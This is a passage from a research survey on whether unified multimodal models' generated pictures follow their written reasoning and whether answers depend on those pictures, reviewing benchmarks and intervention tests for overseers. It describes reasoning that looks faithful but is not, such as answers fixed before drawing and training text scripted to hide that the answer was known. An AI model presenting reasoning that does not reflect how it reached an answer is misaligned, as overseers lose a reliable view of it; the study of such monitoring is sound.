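Developers can continue a conversation by referring to the previous response, or start a new one with all the same visible text and the picture uploaded as a file. Outsiders could compare the model's replies in the two cases as another rough check. A consistent difference would suggest that the original conversation held more than the text and picture, although the service could also be processing the uploaded file differently.

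## Checking whether the picture follows the reasoning before it

When a model draws a route through a maze, the displayed line can match the stored image state perfectly but differ from the written plan, which would mislead anyone who assumed the line showed the plan. The model may have drawn a kind of route common in its training images, or it may have found another route in the input maze while drawing.

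### Drawing with and without the reasoning

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UReason*, built a benchmark of 2,000 prompts that imply a picture without describing it. It has 400 prompts of each type:

- Code: work out what a short program specifies, and draw it.
- Arithmetic: follow a story in which quantities change, and draw the right number of objects.
- Spatial: arrange objects after a series of swaps or according to rules.
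- Attribute: draw an object in its final state, such as a cup of iced coffee after the customer has drunk the coffee.
- Text: infer a word or number from clues, and write it in the picture.

They tested eight open models, all trained to reason in text before drawing, under three conditions:

1. Direct: the model draws from the prompt alone.
2. With reasoning: the model writes its thoughts, then a conclusion that describes the finished picture, and draws with all of this text in its context.
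3. Conclusion alone: the software deletes the prompt and the thoughts, and the same model draws from the conclusion.

The conclusion is the same in the second and third conditions, so a model whose pictures follow its reasoning should do about equally well in both. A large vision-language model judged whether each picture met a specific criterion, such as "two apples on the table and one in the bowl". It agreed with human judges on 92% to 93% of the pictures they checked. These are the percentages of correct pictures on the full test set:

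| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Conclusion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8.2 | 20.2 | 64.6 |
| SRUM | 8.0 | 19.6 | 62.2 |
| UniCoT-v2 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 61.2 |
| Bagel-Zebra-CoT | 7.2 | 16.6 | 53.6 |
| UniCoT | 9.8 | 25.0 | 51.2 |
| ThinkMorph | 7.6 | 18.6 | 50.0 |
| T2I-R1 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 26.0 |
| UniMoE2 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 16.2 |

Reasoning helps every model, but deleting most of it before drawing helps much more. On the text prompts, BAGEL wrote the right word in 13% of its pictures with the reasoning in context and in 87% without it. The model could evidently draw the words, so the surrounding text was interfering with the drawing.

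BAGEL's reasoning was rarely at fault, since its text described the right picture for 93.4% of a 500-prompt subset. It drew that picture 62.6% of the time from the conclusion alone and 17.8% of the time with everything in context. Roughly 31 points of the loss therefore come from limited drawing ability and another 45 from the text left in the context. Even with descriptions that people had checked, BAGEL drew the right picture only 69.6% of the time, which confirms that its drawing ability is limited.

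### Why the extra text does so much damage

Context length explains little of the gap. When Yang and colleagues repeated BAGEL's conclusion eight times, which made the context longer than an average reasoning trace, accuracy fell only from 62.6% to 56.6%. Changing the format or the markers around the text had even less effect.

They then kept the conclusion fixed and varied the thoughts before it. Accuracy was 21.0% with BAGEL's own thoughts restored and 16.4% with thoughts about an unrelated problem. The right reasoning therefore raised accuracy by less than 5 points over irrelevant reasoning, and both gave far lower accuracy than no reasoning at all. BAGEL seems to use everything in its context to generate the picture, without giving the conclusion the priority that a human reader would.

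The resulting pictures can be misleading. In one example, a taco vendor is about to add sour cream when the customer shouts "No dairy!" BAGEL's reasoning correctly leaves out the sour cream, but its picture shows the taco with sour cream. Someone who saw only the picture would conclude that the reasoning was wrong.

A developer could delete the thoughts before each drawing, which would make the picture a better record of the conclusion, although it still wouldn't show how the model reached it. In a maze task, the software would also have to keep the input image. UReason doesn't include tasks with an input image, and the drawing might follow the plan more or less closely when the maze is visible, so the gap may be a different size in these tasks.

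### Where the models attend while drawing

Yang and colleagues also measured how much attention the image positions paid to each part of the text. The figures are averages per text token, in units of 0.0001:

| Model | How it draws | Prompt | Thoughts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | Denoising | 1.85 | 2.56 | 4.85 |
| ThinkMorph | Denoising | 1.09 | 2.06 | 3.26 |
| T2I-R1 | Discrete tokens | 1.61 | 2.53 | 3.65 |

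A token in the conclusion gets the most attention in all three models. A token in the thoughts gets 63% as much in ThinkMorph and 69% as much in T2I-R1, but the thoughts contain more tokens. A full trace was about four times as long as its conclusion on average. If that ratio holds for these two models, the thoughts receive about twice as much total attention as the conclusion.

The two models differ more in how attention changes across layers. In ThinkMorph, attention to the conclusion falls from 6.93 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.34 in the last quarter. In T2I-R1, it goes from 4.01 in the first third to 4.21 in the last third, so the text still gets attention in the late layers.

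Attention is weak evidence of influence, as Chameleon's last image token showed. The experiment with unrelated thoughts is stronger evidence because it changed the text and measured the effect on the pictures.

### Does the gap depend on the architecture?

Discrete tokens show no advantage when the loss is measured relative to each model's conclusion-only score. When the reasoning stays in the context, T2I-R1, which uses discrete tokens, keeps 27% of that score, while BAGEL keeps 31% and ThinkMorph 37%. T2I-R1 loses fewer points than BAGEL (19.0 compared with 44.4), but it gets only 26.0% right from the conclusion alone, so it could not lose 44 points.

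The raw gap can be misleading. ThinkMorph has the same architecture as BAGEL, but its gap is 13 points smaller because its score from the conclusion alone is nearly 15 points lower. Its score with reasoning is slightly below BAGEL's, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that its pictures follow the reasoning better.

The eight models also aren't eight independent tests. ThinkMorph is a fine-tuned BAGEL, Bagel-Zebra-CoT probably is too, judging by its name, and a single discrete-token model can't represent its whole class. The models also differ in training data and in how well they draw. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same data and computation, as Zhou and colleagues did when they compared Transfusion with Chameleon's method. The UReason scores show that the problem occurs with both ways of drawing, but not which one it affects more.

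### Pictures follow the reasoning least on logic problems

Liang, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, scored the reasoning and the picture separately. In 908 tasks, a model receives at least one image and an instruction, reasons in text and generates a new image. GPT-4.1 then rated the quality of the reasoning, the picture's agreement with the reasoning, and the picture's match to the intended result, each converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

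| Model and tasks | Reasoning | Agreement | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana, all tasks | 67.0 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Nano Banana, logic and maths | 78.6 | 66.1 | 55.1 |
| BAGEL with reasoning, all tasks | 54.3 | 64.4 | 52.7 |
| BAGEL with reasoning, logic and maths | 57.7 | 26.2 | 20.8 |
| BAGEL without reasoning, all tasks | – | – | 40.5 |
| BAGEL without reasoning, logic and maths | – | – | 27.1 |

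Both models reasoned better on logic and maths problems than on the tasks as a whole, but their pictures agreed with the reasoning much less. Reasoning even made BAGEL's pictures worse on these problems. This is a reason to doubt that a drawn maze shows the model's plan, since solving a maze is more like these problems than like predicting how a fruit will look after a week.

The agreement scores need some caution because the judge differed from human experts more on the reasoning measures than on image quality. Four experts checked it on 200 examples from each of three models. Nano Banana's higher scores are also hard to interpret because Google doesn't disclose whether a hidden step rewrites the prompt, and Yang and colleagues left it out of their tests for this reason. A system that drew the picture from its conclusion alone would probably score well on agreement.

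Liang and colleagues also included 404 tasks in which the model draws first and then answers a question. On the logic and maths tasks, Nano Banana's intermediate pictures and the reasoning around them scored 14.8 out of 100 for quality, yet the model answered 44.9% of the questions correctly. It answered 42.0% correctly without drawing, so most of its correct answers probably didn't depend on the pictures.

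### Training the steps between text and image

Li and colleagues, who described the maze path drawn through walls but described in the text as clear, call this failure "modal isolation". They argue that it gets worse over a long chain because a wrong picture is harder to interpret correctly, the model bases its next drawing instruction on that misreading, and the next picture drifts further from the plan.

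To address this, the researchers trained BAGEL on the individual steps between text and image, with a separate model for each of four puzzles. The first stage covered the step from image to text. They took correct chains of reasoning and replaced one picture in each with a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then wrote a continuation that identified the error and either requested a new drawing or carried on without one. BAGEL was trained to imitate these continuations.

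Only the second stage uses rewards, and it covers the step from text to image. BAGEL receives a correct chain that ends with a drawing instruction and generates 16 pictures. A judge model compares each with the correct picture for that step, and training makes the matching ones more likely. Neither stage rewards the final answer directly. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Version | Sokoban | Mazes | Altering a scene | Bouncing ball |
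|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 16.7 | 10.1 | 45.3 | 29.3 |
| After the first stage | 43.7 | 67.1 | 87.7 | 70.3 |
| After the second stage | 50.0 | 70.6 | 90.7 | 72.7 |

Most of the gain came in the first stage, which also gave BAGEL thousands of solved examples of each puzzle. The results don't include a version with ordinary fine-tuning on the same puzzles, so they can't show how much of the gain came from learning to notice wrong pictures.

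The second stage's effect on drawing is easier to isolate. The judge accepted 70.9% of pictures on average, up from 64.7%, and 88% in mazes, up from 80%. At 88%, all five pictures in a chain would be right only about 53% of the time if the errors were independent.

Each stage has a drawback for an overseer. In the first, BAGEL learns to notice a wrong picture and continue from what the picture should have shown. This is useful and honest, but it makes the picture irrelevant to the answer. The second stage rewards a match with the correct picture rather than with the text. Because every training instruction was correct, a model that ignored the instruction and solved the maze while drawing would have received the same reward as one that followed it.

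### When the training text is a script

The chains that these models imitate are not records of anyone solving a problem. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the correct answer, the solver's steps and the finished pictures, and had it write the text. Their prompt told it not to reveal that it had them.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkMorph-SSL*, used a similar method to make about 180,000 training examples. Suppose the question is whether a bottle is to the left or right of the camera, and two photographs each show part of the room. The process has three steps:

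1. Software merges the photographs into a panorama and works out the correct answer from the camera angles.
2. A separate vision-language model receives the question, the answer, the photographs and the panorama. It writes one piece of text to go before the panorama and another to go after it.
3. The model in training learns to produce the whole sequence as if it were its own reasoning.

The second-step prompt tells the writer to explain why it needs the view, describe the view as something it generated, and withhold the answer until the end. The picture therefore existed before the reasoning that appears to lead to it.

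The text before the picture may name only the kind of view that comes next, not what it will show. A model trained on such text can write "I will generate a panorama", generate one, and pass any test of whether the picture follows the text. An overseer learns very little from this, because any panorama would match the text.

Fine-tuning on such examples teaches the model the form of a visual argument. It rewards the model for the right closing text, whether the answer came from the panorama or from the original photographs. It may still teach the model to use its pictures, because reading a panorama that makes the answer obvious could be the easiest way to predict the text that follows.

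The results fit the view that drawing a picture before answering isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy. Before this training, Gu and colleagues forced BAGEL to draw before answering each of 500 spatial questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.4% to 41.2%. Replacing the model's picture with a correct one raised accuracy only to 42.0%.

The comparison after training used questions that the model had attempted several times, sometimes with a picture and sometimes without. On questions from the training set, accuracy was 69.4% with a picture and 32.2% without. On a separate benchmark, it was 31.3% with a picture and 18.5% without. This is encouraging, but the model chose when to draw, so the picture may not have caused the difference, as Gu and colleagues also point out.

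### Testing with a contradictory plan

A picture that agrees with the plan may still owe nothing to it, since both can be correct independently. To separate the two, an overseer can change the plan and see whether the picture changes with it. The nearest thing in UReason is the swap to unrelated thoughts, but that kept the conclusion the same. For a maze, the test could go as follows:

1. Choose mazes with two valid routes, A and B, so that solving the maze correctly doesn't favour either one.
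2. Write each plan as facts that can be true or false of a picture, such as "the line enters the third cell of the second row". Include cells that the line must avoid, because models sometimes draw what their reasoning has ruled out.
3. Put plan A in the context as the model's own text, generate 50 pictures from different starting noise, and score every fact separately.
4. Replace plan A with plan B, keep everything else the same, and generate another 50.
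5. Compare the pictures only on the facts that differ between the plans. Both routes begin at the start cell, so a line that begins there proves nothing.

The effect of the plan is then

$$F = P(\text{route A drawn} \mid \text{plan A}) - P(\text{route A drawn} \mid \text{plan B}).$$

Suppose 45 of the 50 pictures show route A under plan A. Whether they follow the plan depends on how many still show route A under plan B. If 42 do, $F$ is only 0.06, and the model is drawing route A almost regardless of the text. If only 3 do, $F$ is 0.84, and the picture is a good record of the plan.

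When $F$ is low, the overseer can delete the earlier thoughts, keep the maze and the final plan, and repeat the test. If $F$ rises, the earlier thoughts were interfering, as in UReason. If $F$ stays low, the model either can't draw the plan or is following something else, such as its own solution to the maze.

A plan that runs through a wall is a harder test. A picture that records the plan should show the line crossing the wall. A model trained to draw correct pictures, as in Li and colleagues' second stage, might instead draw a valid route, which would look better but record the text less accurately.

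A program should do the scoring where possible. An automated judge that scores each fact correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, will misjudge at least one of ten facts in more than half of the pictures.

Some text, such as ThinkMorph's coarse overview of a maze, may contain no plan to test. The right entry is then "no plan stated", because a pass would wrongly imply that the picture followed a plan the model never wrote.

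## Checking whether the answer depends on the picture

Only an intervention on the picture can show whether the model's moves depend on it, even when the drawn route matches the written plan. Lu and colleagues did this with ThinkMorph on six benchmarks. The model's answers depended heavily on the picture in mazes and hardly at all in jigsaws. When searching for small objects, the model did better without its picture.

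### Changing only the picture

Lu and colleagues kept the question and the opening text fixed and changed only what came next. Each change helps to rule out a different explanation:

- A new picture, drawn from different starting noise, shows how much the answer varies when the model draws normally.
- Leaving the picture out, so that the text resumes at once, shows the total loss. Some of that loss may arise only because the model learned to write its answer after a picture.
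- A plain grey image fills the gap but shows nothing. If accuracy stays low, the missing image positions weren't the problem.
- A copy of the input gives the model a second look at the unsolved maze. If accuracy stays low, the model needed the drawn line and not just another look.
- Raw noise shows whether the model reacts to those positions at all. A drop here is weak evidence, because noise can disrupt a model that had no need of the picture.

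After each change, ThinkMorph wrote the rest of its answer afresh. Lu and colleagues also state that the model re-encodes its picture into the context, which BAGEL's code had only made likely. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| What followed the opening text | Mazes (VSP) | Jigsaws (VisPuzzle) | Jigsaws (BLINK) | Visual details (MMVP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's picture | 72.2 | 71.8 | 63.3 | 81.3 |
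| A new picture | 71.2 | 72.3 | 64.7 | 81.0 |
| No picture | 24.2 | 71.5 | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| Grey image | 23.5 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 79.3 |
| Copy of the input | 27.3 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 82.3 |
| Raw noise | 20.3 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Removing the picture lowered ThinkMorph's maze score by 48 points, and showing it the unsolved maze again restored only 3 of them. Its moves therefore almost certainly depend on the route it drew. But the version that Gu and colleagues trained to reason in text alone solved about half of its mazes, so mazes don't always require a drawing.

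On the jigsaws, the picture made no measurable difference, partly because ThinkMorph often stated its answer before it drew. It did so on 41% of the BLINK jigsaws and 28% of the MMVP questions, and it then kept that answer 98% of the time. A viewer who watched it reassemble a jigsaw and then name the missing piece would naturally assume that it had drawn the picture before choosing the piece.

When Lu and colleagues left the picture out, accuracy on the remaining two benchmarks moved in opposite directions. It fell from 75.7% to 74.8% on ChartQA, which asks about charts, and rose from 58.1% to 64.9% on VStar, which asks about small objects in high-resolution photographs. ThinkMorph scored higher still on VStar, 71.7%, when it answered directly, with neither text reasoning nor a picture.

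### Three classes, defined by accuracy

Lu and colleagues call a picture causal if omitting it lowers accuracy, decorative if omitting it makes no significant difference, and harmful if omitting it raises accuracy. ThinkMorph's maze pictures are causal, its VStar pictures are harmful, and its pictures on the other four benchmarks are decorative.

The classes are useful for deciding when a model should draw, which was the paper's purpose. They are less suited to deciding whether a picture records the model's reasoning, because a picture can change many answers without changing overall accuracy.

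To see why, let $b$ be the number of questions that the model gets right only with the picture, and $c$ the number that it gets right only without it. Over $n$ questions, the picture changes accuracy by

$$\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

Lu and colleagues assign the classes with McNemar's test, which checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain. The test finds no significant difference when the two are equal, however large they are. A picture would therefore count as decorative if both were 3, when it has almost no effect, and also if both were 100, when it makes 100 answers right and 100 others wrong.

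An overseer should therefore also compare the individual answers. The natural measure is how often the answer stays the same after an omission, set against how often it stays the same after an ordinary redraw. For ThinkMorph, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Same answer after a redraw | Same answer without a picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (VSP) | 61.2 | 16.8 | 44.4 |
| Jigsaws (VisPuzzle) | 96.5 | 96.0 | 0.5 |
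| Jigsaws (BLINK) | 93.3 | 95.3 | −2.0 |
| Visual details (MMVP) | 98.3 | 97.0 | 1.3 |

On the last three benchmarks, "decorative" is a fair description of the picture, since omitting it changed hardly any more answers than redrawing it did. For mazes, the difference between omitting and redrawing probably understates how much the answer depends on the picture. Two drawings can show different routes, and if the moves follow each drawing, redrawing changes the answer because the model uses the picture. A better baseline would keep the picture and regenerate only the text.

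ThinkMorph's omission results don't carry over to Bagel-Zebra-CoT, another fine-tuned BAGEL that Lu and colleagues tested. Its answers with and without a picture agreed on only 46% to 79% of questions, depending on the benchmark, even where accuracy barely changed. Either the picture made many answers right and many others wrong, or this model's answers vary a great deal from run to run even with the same input. Running it twice with the same picture would distinguish the two explanations.

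Omitting the picture can also fail to reveal real dependence if the model has another way to reach the answer. Suppose it normally reads its moves off the drawn line but can also solve an easy maze from the input alone. Without the picture, it solves the maze from the input and still gets the right answer, so accuracy doesn't change even though the original answer came from the picture.

Replacing the picture with raw noise lowered ThinkMorph's MMVP score by 8.3 points, although leaving the picture out barely lowered it. The model still attends to whatever is in the picture's place, so a sufficiently strange picture could affect answers on a task where ordinary pictures do not.

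### When the picture makes the answer worse

If a wrong picture leads to a wrong answer, the model used the picture, and someone who looks at it may be able to see where the error came from. For oversight, a fall in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model uses pictures, although people may take it as a sign that the model can't. A picture the model ignores can be perfectly accurate without explaining the answer.

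Harmful pictures seem to be common. *Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested models without training them to reason with pictures. A vision-language model received a question about an image and wrote a short hint describing a helper picture, such as an enlarged view of one corner. An image generator drew the helper picture, and the vision-language model answered using both images.

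The researchers built 13 pipelines by pairing each of three vision-language models with each of four generators and adding Gemini 3.0 Flash with Nano Banana. Across ten tasks, drawing lowered accuracy in 106 of the 130 comparisons. The average loss was 3.7 points over all 130 comparisons and was largest on VStar, at 21 points.

They also tested two unified models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, each of which wrote the hint, drew the picture and answered. Both lost accuracy on eight of the ten tasks. These are some of the results, in per cent:

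| Task | BAGEL, direct | BAGEL, with picture | Janus-Pro, direct | Janus-Pro, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects (VStar) | 67.0 | 47.6 | 47.1 | 42.9 |
| Robotics scenes (ERQA) | 43.2 | 40.8 | 34.5 | 20.3 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 41.8 | 49.9 | 37.4 | 28.0 |
| Would an object fit? (RoboSpatial) | 46.7 | 72.4 | 34.3 | 24.8 |
| Visual puzzles (VisualPuzzles) | 26.2 | 25.2 | 16.1 | 17.4 |

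BAGEL's 25.7-point gain on RoboSpatial is the largest change in either direction. Yu and colleagues suggest that drawing the object in place helps because it shows exactly what the question is about. But "Would it fit?" is a yes-or-no question, so the gain could also arise because a picture of the object already in the gap pushes the model towards "yes".

#### Separating the picture from the hint

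The comparisons with direct answering change several things at once, because the direct run has no hint, no second turn and no picture. A fall in accuracy could come from any of them. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a tighter test with Qwen3-VL 8B as the reader and FLUX.1-Kontext as the generator. The question, the hint and the final instruction were the same in every condition, and only the image in the final turn differed:

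| Image in the final turn | VStar | RoboSpatial ("Would it fit?") | Charts (ChartQAPro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.21 | 59.05 | 39.86 |
| Second copy of the original | 58.64 | 52.38 | 39.79 |
| Generated helper | 49.74 | 60.95 | 39.79 |

On VStar, adding the generated picture lowered accuracy by 10.47 points compared with the hint alone. Adding a second copy of the original lowered it by only 1.57 points, so most of the drop came from what the generated picture showed, not from having an extra image in the context. With the generated picture, 28 of the 191 answers went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. If the picture had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 800 tries.

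The RoboSpatial result also suggests that the picture itself may have contributed little to the large gains on that task. In the main experiment, this pair of models gained 8.9 points there from drawing. With the hint held fixed, the picture added 1.9 points (95% confidence interval −5.7 to 8.6).

On the charts, accuracy with the generated picture was within a tenth of a point of accuracy with the hint alone. But the picture turned 28 right answers into wrong ones and 27 wrong answers into right ones, changes that nearly cancelled out. The model generated text without random sampling, so chance in the text is unlikely to have caused them.

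These figures come from two separate models working together, not from a unified model. They also can't be compared with those from the main experiment, where the same pair scored 69.6% on VStar, 20 points higher than here. That gap suggests that differences in the set-up affect the score more than the picture does.

The way the software returns a picture to the model can matter just as much. Yu and colleagues compared processing the whole conversation again with reusing the key-value cache and adding only the new image. With Qwen-Image-Edit as the generator, the first method scored 50.8% on VStar and the second scored 32.4%, and the researchers could not explain the gap. An overseer must therefore return every replacement picture in the same way as the original, or the effect of a software difference could be mistaken for dependence on the picture.

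#### Where the failures began

Yu and colleagues examined 10 to 20 failures from each of several benchmarks and identified the first step that went wrong. This was the hint in 66% of the failures, the picture in 28%, and the final answer in 6%. On charts and VStar, the hint often specified the right picture, but the generator lost a fine detail. In one example, a small blue stool became a large white one. On most other tasks, the hint specified the wrong picture, typically a generic enlargement that missed the relevant part.

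These labels show where an error appeared, but not whether it caused the wrong answer. A model that ignored a bad picture and failed for another reason would get the same label. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence. For 43 VStar questions whose hints asked for a crop or an enlargement, the researchers cut that region from the original photograph. The model answered 31 correctly with the real crop, 30 with no helper image and 22 with a generated one. So the requests were reasonable, and the generated images lowered accuracy.

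In a separate maze test, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 44.7% with no helper, 49.8% with a correct reference picture and 40.0% with the usual generated picture. The gap of about ten points between the two pictures suggests that the picture affects the answer, but the model still got about half of the questions wrong with the correct one.

Explaining ThinkMorph's accuracy loss on VStar requires the same kind of control, because omitting the picture removes both its content and the extra image positions. Lu and colleagues found that stopping the picture's generation after 8 denoising steps did almost no harm, with accuracy at 64.4%. The finished picture therefore probably misled the model, since the presence of a picture alone wasn't the problem.

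### Lessons from cropped photographs

Researchers have studied the same question for longer in models that zoom into a given photograph. Their results don't transfer directly. A crop contains pixels from the original photograph, which usually remains available, so the model can recover from a bad crop more easily than from a lost drawing. The methods and their pitfalls are still relevant here.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* tests whether errors in a model's written reasoning affect its accuracy more than errors in the image crops it uses. In one condition, GPT-4o inserted mistakes into the text and the crops stayed the same. In the other, the text stayed the same and each crop came from a wrong part of the photograph. The model DeepEyes lost 13.09 points of accuracy on VStar with the damaged text. With the wrong crops it lost 1.05 points, which is too small a drop to distinguish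 from chance.

DeepEyes may reason in text and ignore its crops, as these results suggest, but holding the text fixed can hide a model's use of its pictures. Suppose a model draws a route, writes "the line goes right twice and then down", and lists its moves. An overseer who deletes the picture but replays that sentence will get the same moves, because the sentence contains what the picture showed. The result would suggest that the moves didn't depend on the picture, even though the model had read and described it.

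The overseer must therefore stop the replay at the picture and have the model regenerate everything after it. Deleting suspicious sentences is not enough, because even a neutral phrase such as "Let me check this" can carry information about the picture in its cached keys and values. The software has to recompute those keys and values as well.

Text before the picture can also leak the answer. If the plan already lists the moves, the model can copy them from there, and an omission will have little effect. That result is correct, because the answer didn't need the picture.

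*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* also tested whether training can make the images matter more, by adding a reward for crops that contain enough information for a separate model to answer the question. On VStar, the share of such crops rose from 41% in the baseline model, Pixel-Reasoner, to 76%. The effect of swapping in wrong crops grew only from −1.64 to −3.66 points. Training can thus make pictures much more informative without increasing the model's reliance on them to the same degree.

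#### Measuring the effect immediately

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoid the leak by reading the model's preference as soon as the crop arrives, before it can write anything more. They add a marker that prompts for an answer and record the probability of each option. The gap is

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{strongest wrong option}).$$

They measure this gap after the real crop and again after a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the photograph. The text up to that point is identical, so the difference isolates what the crop showed:

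$$\text{Visual Evidence Gain} = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{counterfactual}}.$$

The random crop was an essential control, because the real-crop result alone would have made DeepEyes's crops look more helpful than they were. DeepEyes's gap rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so most of the increase did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the effect came from the crop's content.

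A picture cannot help a model that is already certain of its answer. Wang and colleagues found that the gap had already passed 0.95 in 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls for a crop. ThinkMorph similarly output its jigsaw answer before drawing, but Qwen3-VL-8B's certainty may not appear in its text. Measuring the gap just before a drawing starts would reveal such certainty.

For mazes, an overseer could score a whole list of moves instead of one option. Wang and colleagues use a similar method for open-ended questions, computing the average log-probability per token of the correct answer. However, this method measures only the model's immediate preference, so a model that needs several sentences to trace a line would seem not to depend on the picture.

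#### Models that notice the change

Wang and colleagues also replaced every crop with a random one during complete runs and let the models continue from the random crops. DeepEyes went from 83.3% to 83.8% on VStar, again with no sign that the crops mattered. Another model, Mini-o3, fell from 87.8% to 23.6%.

That 64-point drop overstates how much information Mini-o3 got from its crops. In many runs, the model detected that the crop didn't match its request and requested another, and 84.8% of the runs reached the call limit. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly, so running out of calls caused only part of the drop.

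A drawing model could behave the same way, especially if it is trained as Li and colleagues trained BAGEL, to identify wrong pictures and request new ones. An overseer who swaps a picture should record how often the model redraws it and count those runs separately from runs in which the model continues without redrawing.

### Replacing one route with another

Removing the picture shows whether the model does worse without it. Replacing it with a different one can show more, because a model that uses the picture should then give a specific new answer. If the line in the new picture goes down instead of right and the model's moves change to match, coincidence and general confusion are poor explanations.

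In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 300 visual reasoning tasks and trained models to solve them by generating images, video or a mixture of images and text. In the models that mixed images and text, degrading the written reasoning had little effect compared with removing the intermediate pictures. Corrupting or replacing a picture could predictably worsen the final answer or steer it toward a different one.

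This is the opposite of the pattern in DeepEyes, but the tasks differ. VBVR-Pro uses problems whose solutions depend on changes in what is visible, and it scores generated images and videos. Building on the previous drawing would help a model draw the next state of a board, whereas a model whose final answer is a list of moves can rely on text or on the original maze.

An overseer could run the same kind of test on a model that ends with moves:

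1. Choose a maze with two valid routes, A and B, and let the model write its opening text. Keep only cases in which the text doesn't name a route.
2. Generate pictures from different starting noise until some show route A and others show route B. This keeps both pictures in the model's own style.
3. Continue 50 times from a picture of route A and 50 times from a picture of route B, writing all later text afresh.
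4. Continue another 50 times with no picture.

The measure of interest is how far the replacement redirects the answer:

$$R = P(\text{moves B} \mid \text{picture B}) - P(\text{moves B} \mid \text{picture A}).$$

Here are invented results for two models, with 50 runs in each row:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of route A: lists A | 46 | 45 |
| Picture of route A: lists B | 3 | 4 |
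| Picture of route B: lists B | 43 | 5 |
| No picture: lists a valid route | 41 | 41 |

Leaving the picture out suggests that neither model needs it much, but replacing it reveals a difference between them. Model C follows whichever route the picture shows, with $R = 0.80$, though it can also solve the maze without the picture. Model D lists route A whatever the picture shows, with $R = 0.02$.

The overseer can then repeat the test with opening text that names route A and a picture that shows route B. If the model lists route A, it relies on its text over its picture when the two conflict. That would matter for a model whose pictures often don't match its plans, such as BAGEL.

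The replacement has to go into whatever the model keeps, such as the image tokens for Anole or the picture file for ThinkMorph. Hao and colleagues did this when they swapped the latent in CLEAR, but they used a damaged photograph rather than an alternative with its own predicted answer.

### Why these results can't rank the designs

The three models that Lu and colleagues compare, ThinkMorph, Bagel-Zebra-CoT and BAGEL-Canvas, are all fine-tuned versions of BAGEL, yet their dependence on the picture ranges from very strong to none. On VStar, leaving the picture out raised ThinkMorph's accuracy by 6.8 points but lowered Bagel-Zebra-CoT's from 52.9% to 40.3%. These two models draw by the same method, so training and task must account for much of how a model uses its pictures.

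In work on discrete-token models, Li, Wu and colleagues compared separately trained versions of Anole, a comparison that can't show what a particular picture contributed. Serra and colleagues blocked and swapped activations inside Chameleon, but only for images that the user supplied. Neither experiment repeats Lu and colleagues' tests, which omitted or replaced the model's own drawings.

Yu and colleagues ran the same tests on BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which draws with discrete tokens. But the two models also differ in training, resolution and baseline accuracy at answering questions. *UniG2U-Bench* lists image-editing training for BAGEL but not for Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro had therefore never learned to draw a helper picture based on a photograph, and its large losses may reflect that more than its use of tokens.

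*UniG2U-Bench* covers over 30 models and finds that drawing before answering usually lowers accuracy, but raises it on spatial tasks, visual illusions and problems that take several rounds. It gives no draw-first score to models that weren't trained for image editing, so four of the five models it classes as autoregressive, including Janus-Pro and X-Omni, have no such score. It also has GPT-4o rate how well each answer agrees with the generated picture. This rating can't show that the answer depends on the picture, because an answer determined before drawing can also agree with it.

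In these studies, how much the answer depends on the picture varies with the task and the training. None of them applies the same interventions to a discrete-token model and a denoising model with matched training, so they do not show whether either method of generating the picture makes the answer depend on it more.

Such a comparison could start with the Zebra-CoT dataset, which has 182,384 training examples of interleaved reasoning from 18 tasks, according to Xu and colleagues. Bagel-Zebra-CoT could be the model that generates pictures by denoising, and a version of Anole trained on the same examples could be the one that uses discrete tokens. Researchers would give both models the same questions, remove or replace each model's own pictures, and count how many more answers change than normally do between runs.

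Even if Anole and BAGEL were tested on the same examples, their base models would still differ. If Anole drew mazes badly, its answers might not depend on the drawings for that reason alone. The researchers could limit this problem by using only mazes on which both models had drawn a valid route. To remove it, they would need to add these interventions to a controlled comparison like the one by Zhou and colleagues.

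## Reading the steps taken while the picture is drawn

Removing or replacing a finished picture shows how the model used it afterwards, but not how the model arrived at it. An overseer needs records of the drawing process to learn that.

### What an operator can log

#### Discrete tokens

Replaying the saved tokens through a model like Chameleon also recovers the probabilities of the codes that the sampler did not choose. In a masked-diffusion model such as Intern Lumina U2, the order in which the tokens appeared may also show which part of a route the model fixed first.

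The codes that the sampler passed over sound like the best evidence of rejected plans, but there are usually far too many of them. The usual measure of how open a choice is, entropy, appears in *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis* (2026) as

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of code $j$ at one position. With base-2 logarithms the unit is bits, and an even choice among 16,384 codes gives 14. *Ada-TokenCom* (2026) reports a closely related quantity, the average of $-\log_2 p$ for the codes that actually came next in photographs. For two versions of LlamaGen, which draws one token at a time, the averages were 11.2 and 11.4 bits. That is about as uncertain as an even choice among 2,400 to 2,700 codes, and most of these probably differ in texture rather than in content.

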